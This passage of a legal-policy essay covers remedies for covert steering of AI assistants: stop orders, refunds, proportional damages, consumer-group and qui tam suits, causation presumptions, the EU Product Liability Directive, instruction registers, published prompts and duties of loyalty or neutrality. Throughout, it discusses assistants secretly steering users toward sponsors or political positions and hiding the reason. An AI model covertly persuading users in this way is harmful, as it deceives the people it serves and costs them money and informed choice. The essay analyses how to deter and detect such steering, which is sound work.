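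Managers might also worry that every product decision will become a legal complaint. An assistant in an office program will naturally suggest the company's own calendar. If users would expect this, an engineer who objects to it has not uncovered covert steering. Her case is much stronger if the company also tells the assistant to hide the reason for its recommendation. The company can avoid most of the problem by telling users that it promotes its own calendar.

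## Remedies, and rules that would let a complaint begin without proof of individual harm

A successful complaint will usually stop the steering but is much less likely to compensate the people who were misled. In comparable cases, authorities have made companies correct their claims, notify customers, refund money and delete a model. Refunds are the hardest to arrange, because covert steering can cost the public millions while each victim loses a few dollars and can't prove it. Legislators and scholars have proposed several ways around this problem, but most help only people who already know about the steering.

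### What authorities and courts have ordered

The most common remedy is an order to stop. The FTC ordered LendEDU, a loan-comparison site, to stop misrepresenting how it ranked lenders. A company that breaks such an order risks penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A provider could comply within minutes if the steering is one line in a system prompt.

LendEDU also had to pay, but the FTC now has less leverage to get money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from going straight to federal court for refunds. To get refunds for a first breach of Section 5, the FTC generally has to win an order in its own proceedings and then convince a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Large refunds now tend to come from narrower statutes. In September 2025, Amazon settled claims under a law on online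 subscriptions, agreeing to refund $1.5 billion to people it had allegedly tricked into joining Prime. Many received up to $51 automatically because Amazon's records showed they had signed up through certain screens and hardly used the service.

Courts can also order a company to correct a false impression. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld an order that made the maker of Listerine spend about $10 million on advertisements admitting that the mouthwash did not prevent colds. Corrections made through an AI assistant could be more precise, such as telling a user that an airline had paid for the recommendation she received last month. A simpler remedy is to notify customers. Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector, had to email its customers about its settlement with the FTC. For political steering, correction and notice may be the only remedies, since the user has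 no purchase to refund.

Users seldom obtain a company's profits. Honey's users asked for its commissions and failed. The Lanham Act lets a competitor that wins a false-advertising case ask for the defendant's profits, but any profits awarded go to the competitor rather than to users.

The most drastic remedy is to delete the model. The FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete the models it had built from users' photos and videos, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues, in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, took this as a sign that regulators would not hesitate to have a flawed model scrapped. The agency has since become more cautious. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such deletions as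 "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*.

Deletion also suits steering less well than it suited the Everalbum case. Everalbum was accused of misusing the photos themselves, whereas most of a steered assistant's training may be lawful. A better order would require the provider to return to the last version without the sponsor's examples and retrain from there. Someone would have to check the result, which is difficult if the preference appears only for certain customers.

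### When nobody kept the answers

An order to stop or a penalty based on revenue does not require records of past conversations, but refunds and individual corrections usually do. Suppose a provider has kept its prompt history and account records but deleted the chats. An investigator could establish that the assistant favoured brand A's vacuum cleaners for six weeks and identify who had an account then. She could not tell who asked about vacuum cleaners or what the assistant recommended to them.

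The provider could still email every account holder and refund part of six weeks' subscription fees. Free users would get only the email. A penalty for each steered answer would require an estimate of how many there were, perhaps from rerunning a sample of typical questions with the old prompt. That works only if the provider has also kept the old model.

### A loss of $1.38 million that nobody can prove

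Salvi and colleagues found that concealed persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 13.8 percentage points, compared with a chatbot that merely placed those books first. (Subtracting the rounded rates, 40.7 and 26.8 per cent, gives 13.9.) Suppose steering has the same effect on a million purchases, and each diverted buyer pays $10 more than she otherwise would have:

1,000,000 × 0.138 × $10 = $1,380,000

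The $10 figure is an assumption, since the books in the experiment cost between $2.99 and $10 in total. No victim loses more than $10, and filing a lawsuit in an American federal court costs $405. About 407,000 people chose the sponsored product, but the probability that the steering caused any one of those choices is only about 34 per cent, so an ordinary court would award them nothing.

The same court would overcompensate the victims of open persuasion. Open persuasion moved 34.4 buyers in every hundred, for a loss of $3.44 million, and the probability that it caused any given purchase of the sponsored product was 56 per cent. If that probability allowed each of the product's 612,000 buyers to recover $10, the provider would pay $6.12 million.

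A court could avoid both errors by awarding each buyer the $10 multiplied by the probability of causation. In the concealed case, each buyer would receive $3.39, and the 407,000 payments would total $1.38 million. California's highest court accepted a similar compromise in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its market share. With proportional payments for steering, the provider would pay the right total, but about two-thirds of the money would go to people who had lost nothing, and each real victim would recover a third of her loss.

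A penalty equal to the total harm, here $1.38 million, may still not deter a provider. If authorities catch one such scheme in ten, the provider would pay $138,000 on average, but it would earn $276,000 if a sponsor paid it $2 for every diverted sale. The penalty would have to be $13.8 million for the expected cost to match the harm.

German law has a remedy designed for scattered losses like these. Consumer associations can sue to make a company surrender profits to the federal treasury if it made them at the expense of many customers through deliberate or grossly negligent unfair practices. Nobody has to identify the customers. Associations rarely use this remedy, partly because they take on the legal risk and the treasury gets the money.

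### What each proposal would supply

Most proposals supply only one or two of the things a complainant needs: knowledge, proof and a right to be heard.

| Proposal | Knowledge | Proof | Right to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed damages per violation | No | Removes the need to measure the loss | Partly, mainly in state courts |
| Standing for consumer organisations | A little, if they pay for tests | Removes the need to prove a buyer's loss | Yes |
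| Private suits on the state's behalf | Yes, if rewards attract insiders | Often, through insiders' documents | Yes |
| Presumption of causation | No | Yes, once someone has shown the steering | No |
| Duty to keep and disclose records | Yes, if outsiders can inspect them | Yes | No |
| Published system prompts | Yes, for steering in the prompt | Yes, for steering in the prompt | No |
| Duty of loyalty | No | Removes the need for a broken promise | Partly |
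| Neutrality rule | A little, through listed sources | Depends on the definition of neutrality | Only if the law lets users enforce it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Yes, for a few kinds of harm | Yes, for the same kinds |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | No | Partly | No |

### Fixed damages

If a law promised $500 to everyone who bought a product on secretly sponsored advice, nobody would have to work out what a buyer steered to a worse vacuum cleaner would have paid for a better one. The sum would also make cases worth a lawyer's time. Standing rules would still keep buyers who had suffered no concrete harm out of federal court, so such a law would work best in state courts.

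The drawback is that total damages can far exceed the harm. At $500 each, 407,000 buyers would receive $203.5 million, about 147 times their combined loss. Illinois had this problem with its law on fingerprints and other biometric data. In 2023 its highest court ruled that every scan of an employee's finger could count as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once. A steering law would need a similar limit from the start, since one user may receive hundreds of steered answers. Capping total damages at several times the provider's gain would still deter steering without bankrupting a company over a small scheme.

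### Consumer organisations

The District of Columbia's consumer law lets a public-interest organisation sue on behalf of consumers if it has a sufficient connection to their interests. In 2021 the District's highest court held that the Animal Legal Defense Fund could sue Hormel for allegedly misleading shoppers with advertisements for its "Natural Choice" meats, without showing that the advertisements had harmed the group itself. The law also lets individuals sue over a product or service they bought in order to test it. This would suit volunteers running paired tests, though courts may still require them to show some injury of their own.

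This is probably the best American remedy for harm spread across many users, because an organisation can spend $20,000 on testing to stop a practice that costs each user $3. Its European counterparts can already bring representative actions. But organisations choose their own causes, so a group with strong political views could sue every provider whose chatbot gave answers it disliked, and defending even a weak case is expensive. Limiting these suits to undisclosed payments and broken promises would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude much political steering. The District's law also has limited geographic reach, so a provider could correct its answers there and nowhere else.

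### Suits on the state's behalf

A legislature could instead let private people enforce the state's own claim and keep part of the penalty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), reasoning that the government had suffered the injury and assigned part of its claim. The person who sues therefore does not need to have suffered a loss. California has used a version of this since 2004 for breaches of employment law. Workers notify the state, sue if it does not take over the case, and share 35 per cent of the penalties.

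For covert steering, the law would have to allow complaints from people who had not been harmed, above all the provider's staff. Letting staff bring complaints and keep part of the penalty would do more to expose it than any other proposal. An engineer who kept a quarter of a $13.8 million penalty would receive $3.45 million, which might make up for losing her job and her shares.

The reward also attracts bad cases. California employers complained for years that lawyers were suing over trivial payslip errors and settling for fees, and in 2024 the state reduced penalties for employers that had tried to comply. The federal version, the False Claims Act, also faces a constitutional challenge. A judge in Florida held in 2024 that it gives private people power that belongs to the executive branch, although most courts have disagreed. A state could screen out weak cases by letting its attorney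 general dismiss them, but then a politician would again decide which cases of steering to pursue.

### Presuming that the steering caused the loss

Under a presumption of causation, a buyer would have to prove the steering, and the provider would then have to show that it had not changed her choice. EU law similarly presumes that price-fixing cartels cause harm unless their members prove otherwise. A provider that sells influence has probably measured how well it works, which the buyer cannot do.

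But the presumption would be false for most of the people it helped. In the concealed example, about 269,000 of the 407,000 buyers would have chosen the sponsored product anyway. The provider could hardly prove which buyers those were, so it would pay $4.07 million for a loss of $1.38 million. A fairer rule would presume a share of the loss, based on the best available experiment, and let either side prove a better figure.

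The European Commission proposed a weaker presumption in its AI Liability Directive of September 2022. Under Article 4, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, a claimant would have had to prove that the provider was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output, but she would still have had to prove that the output caused her damage. For example, the court could have presumed that a sponsor's instruction led the assistant to recommend a $400 flight, but the claimant would have had to prove that the recommendation led her to book it, which nobody can prove when the persuasion is concealed.

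Claims about ordinary shopping assistants would also have benefited least from the proposal's other rules. Courts could have ordered disclosure only about high-risk systems, and for other systems they would have applied the presumption only when the claimant faced excessive difficulty. But the proposal covered any kind of damage that national law recognises, and companies as well as individuals, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). A demoted seller might therefore have been able to use it.

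In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Parliament's consumer committee called the directive premature and unnecessary that May (both events are covered in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October (EAPIL (2025), *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*). Incidents involving AI agents have revived the argument over liability, which Jahangir (2026) discussed with the socialist MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Restoring the old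 text would do little for steered users unless it were extended to cover the link between an assistant's answer and the user's decision.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The evidence rules in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) are much more favourable to claimants, but the directive excludes most of the losses that steering causes. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. AI systems count as products whether people install them or use them online, according to the preamble in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Free assistants also count if a business supplies them.

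A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose evidence. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service. She normally has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, which helps when the steering was secret.

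All this applies only to death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. The preamble excludes "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without any such harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, stating that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. A shopper who overpays €40 for a vacuum cleaner gets nothing under the directive. If a drug company paid to have an assistant play down a safer alternative, and the company's drug damaged a patient's kidneys, she might recover her medical costs and lost wages.

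Even the patient could have difficulty, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient would reply that her complaint was about the software that composed the advice, and that the preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers, but courts have not yet decided whether that argument succeeds.

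Timing is also a point of dispute. ChatGPT reached the market in 2022, so a claimant may have to rely on a new version or a "substantial modification" made after the deadline. If that modification introduced the steering, the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was fine at launch.

The directive also works through national laws, and some are late. As updated in August 2026, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Germany's parliament followed in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The national versions also differ on disclosure. Denmark's draft lets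 courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, such as a list of every instruction that mentioned a sponsor. Finland's draft rules out fines to enforce disclosure.

### Records and published prompts

Under the directive's preamble, a court should presume that a product was defective if it lacks logs that the law requires. The same idea would suit a steering law. A legislature could require providers to keep a register of every instruction or set of training examples that favours a named company, product or politician, with its dates, its author and any payment. If the register for March were missing, a court would presume that the alleged steering had taken place that month. Deleting the evidence, which may help a provider at present, would then count against it.

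Records that include conversations threaten users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. A register of instructions would avoid most of this problem because it would contain no users' messages. It would show what the provider told the assistant to do but not which users acted on the answers, so it would support penalties better than refunds.

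Publishing system prompts, as xAI promised to do in 2025, would let anyone look for steering without going to court. The instruction protecting Musk and Trump lasted only days once users could read it. But a provider that expects its prompts to be read can train the preference into the model instead, and a published prompt may help attackers or competitors. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of prompts and model behaviour, which would keep the text confidential but require trust in the auditor. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), which campaigns on the effects of technology, wants companies to reveal what their assistants are optimised for. This disclosure would also cover training, so a provider would have to admit that it rewarded its model for advertising revenue even if nobody had written an instruction to promote anything.

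### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require a provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own when its assistant gives advice. American investment advisers already owe their clients such a duty. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an adviser had bought shares, recommended them to clients and sold them when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that a court could order the adviser to disclose this practice even without proof that it intended to harm clients or that they had lost money. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold people's data.

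The duty would apply to an assistant's provider even if it had promised nothing, a case that American deception law struggles to cover. It would also cover a hidden preference for the provider's own products. Even some in the advertising industry accept the principle. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the trade body NAI, describes a recommendation shaped by a hidden financial relationship as "a distortion of the guidance the user came for".

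Lina Khan and David Pozen, two critics of Balkin's proposal, argued in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty is also vague. An investment client wants a good return at a tolerable risk, but nobody can say what loyalty requires when a user asks about abortion or her marriage. Judges would have to decide this case by case, and providers might respond by making assistants agree with every user.

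A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Salvi and colleagues propose separating the recommendation function from commercial objectives, and Snyder calls for a "verifiable separation" between recommendations and paid content. Under such a rule, the part of the system that chooses a flight would have no information about which airlines pay. An auditor could check compliance by reading the inputs, without deciding which flight was best. Labels had only a weak effect in the bookshop experiment, which makes this rule more attractive than another disclosure rule.

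### Neutrality for assistants

A general neutrality rule would prohibit assistants from favouring any company or political side. It would cover the most kinds of steering, including an owner's unpaid political preferences, but someone would have to define a neutral answer. The FTC declined to impose a general neutrality duty on Google's search results in 2013, even though a list of links is much simpler than a conversation. In the United States, a government definition of political neutrality would probably violate the First Amendment.

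Srinivasan proposes a modest version of "assistant neutrality" on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that does not prescribe rankings. Assistants would disclose their sources with links where feasible, and users could easily change which assistant their phone or browser opens. Competing assistants would get access to search indexes and key datasets on fair commercial terms. Providers would also have to publish a few figures, such as how often answers name their sources.

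This would help testers notice that an assistant relies on partisan sites or on its owner's pages. It would not reveal that a brand had paid to be listed first among several well-sourced recommendations, or that the assistant had cited accurate reviews but ignored a cheaper product. A rule that payment must never change an answer would prohibit the paid placement, and an investigator with inside access could check whether a provider obeyed it. That rule would not cover an owner who tilted political answers out of conviction, without being paid.
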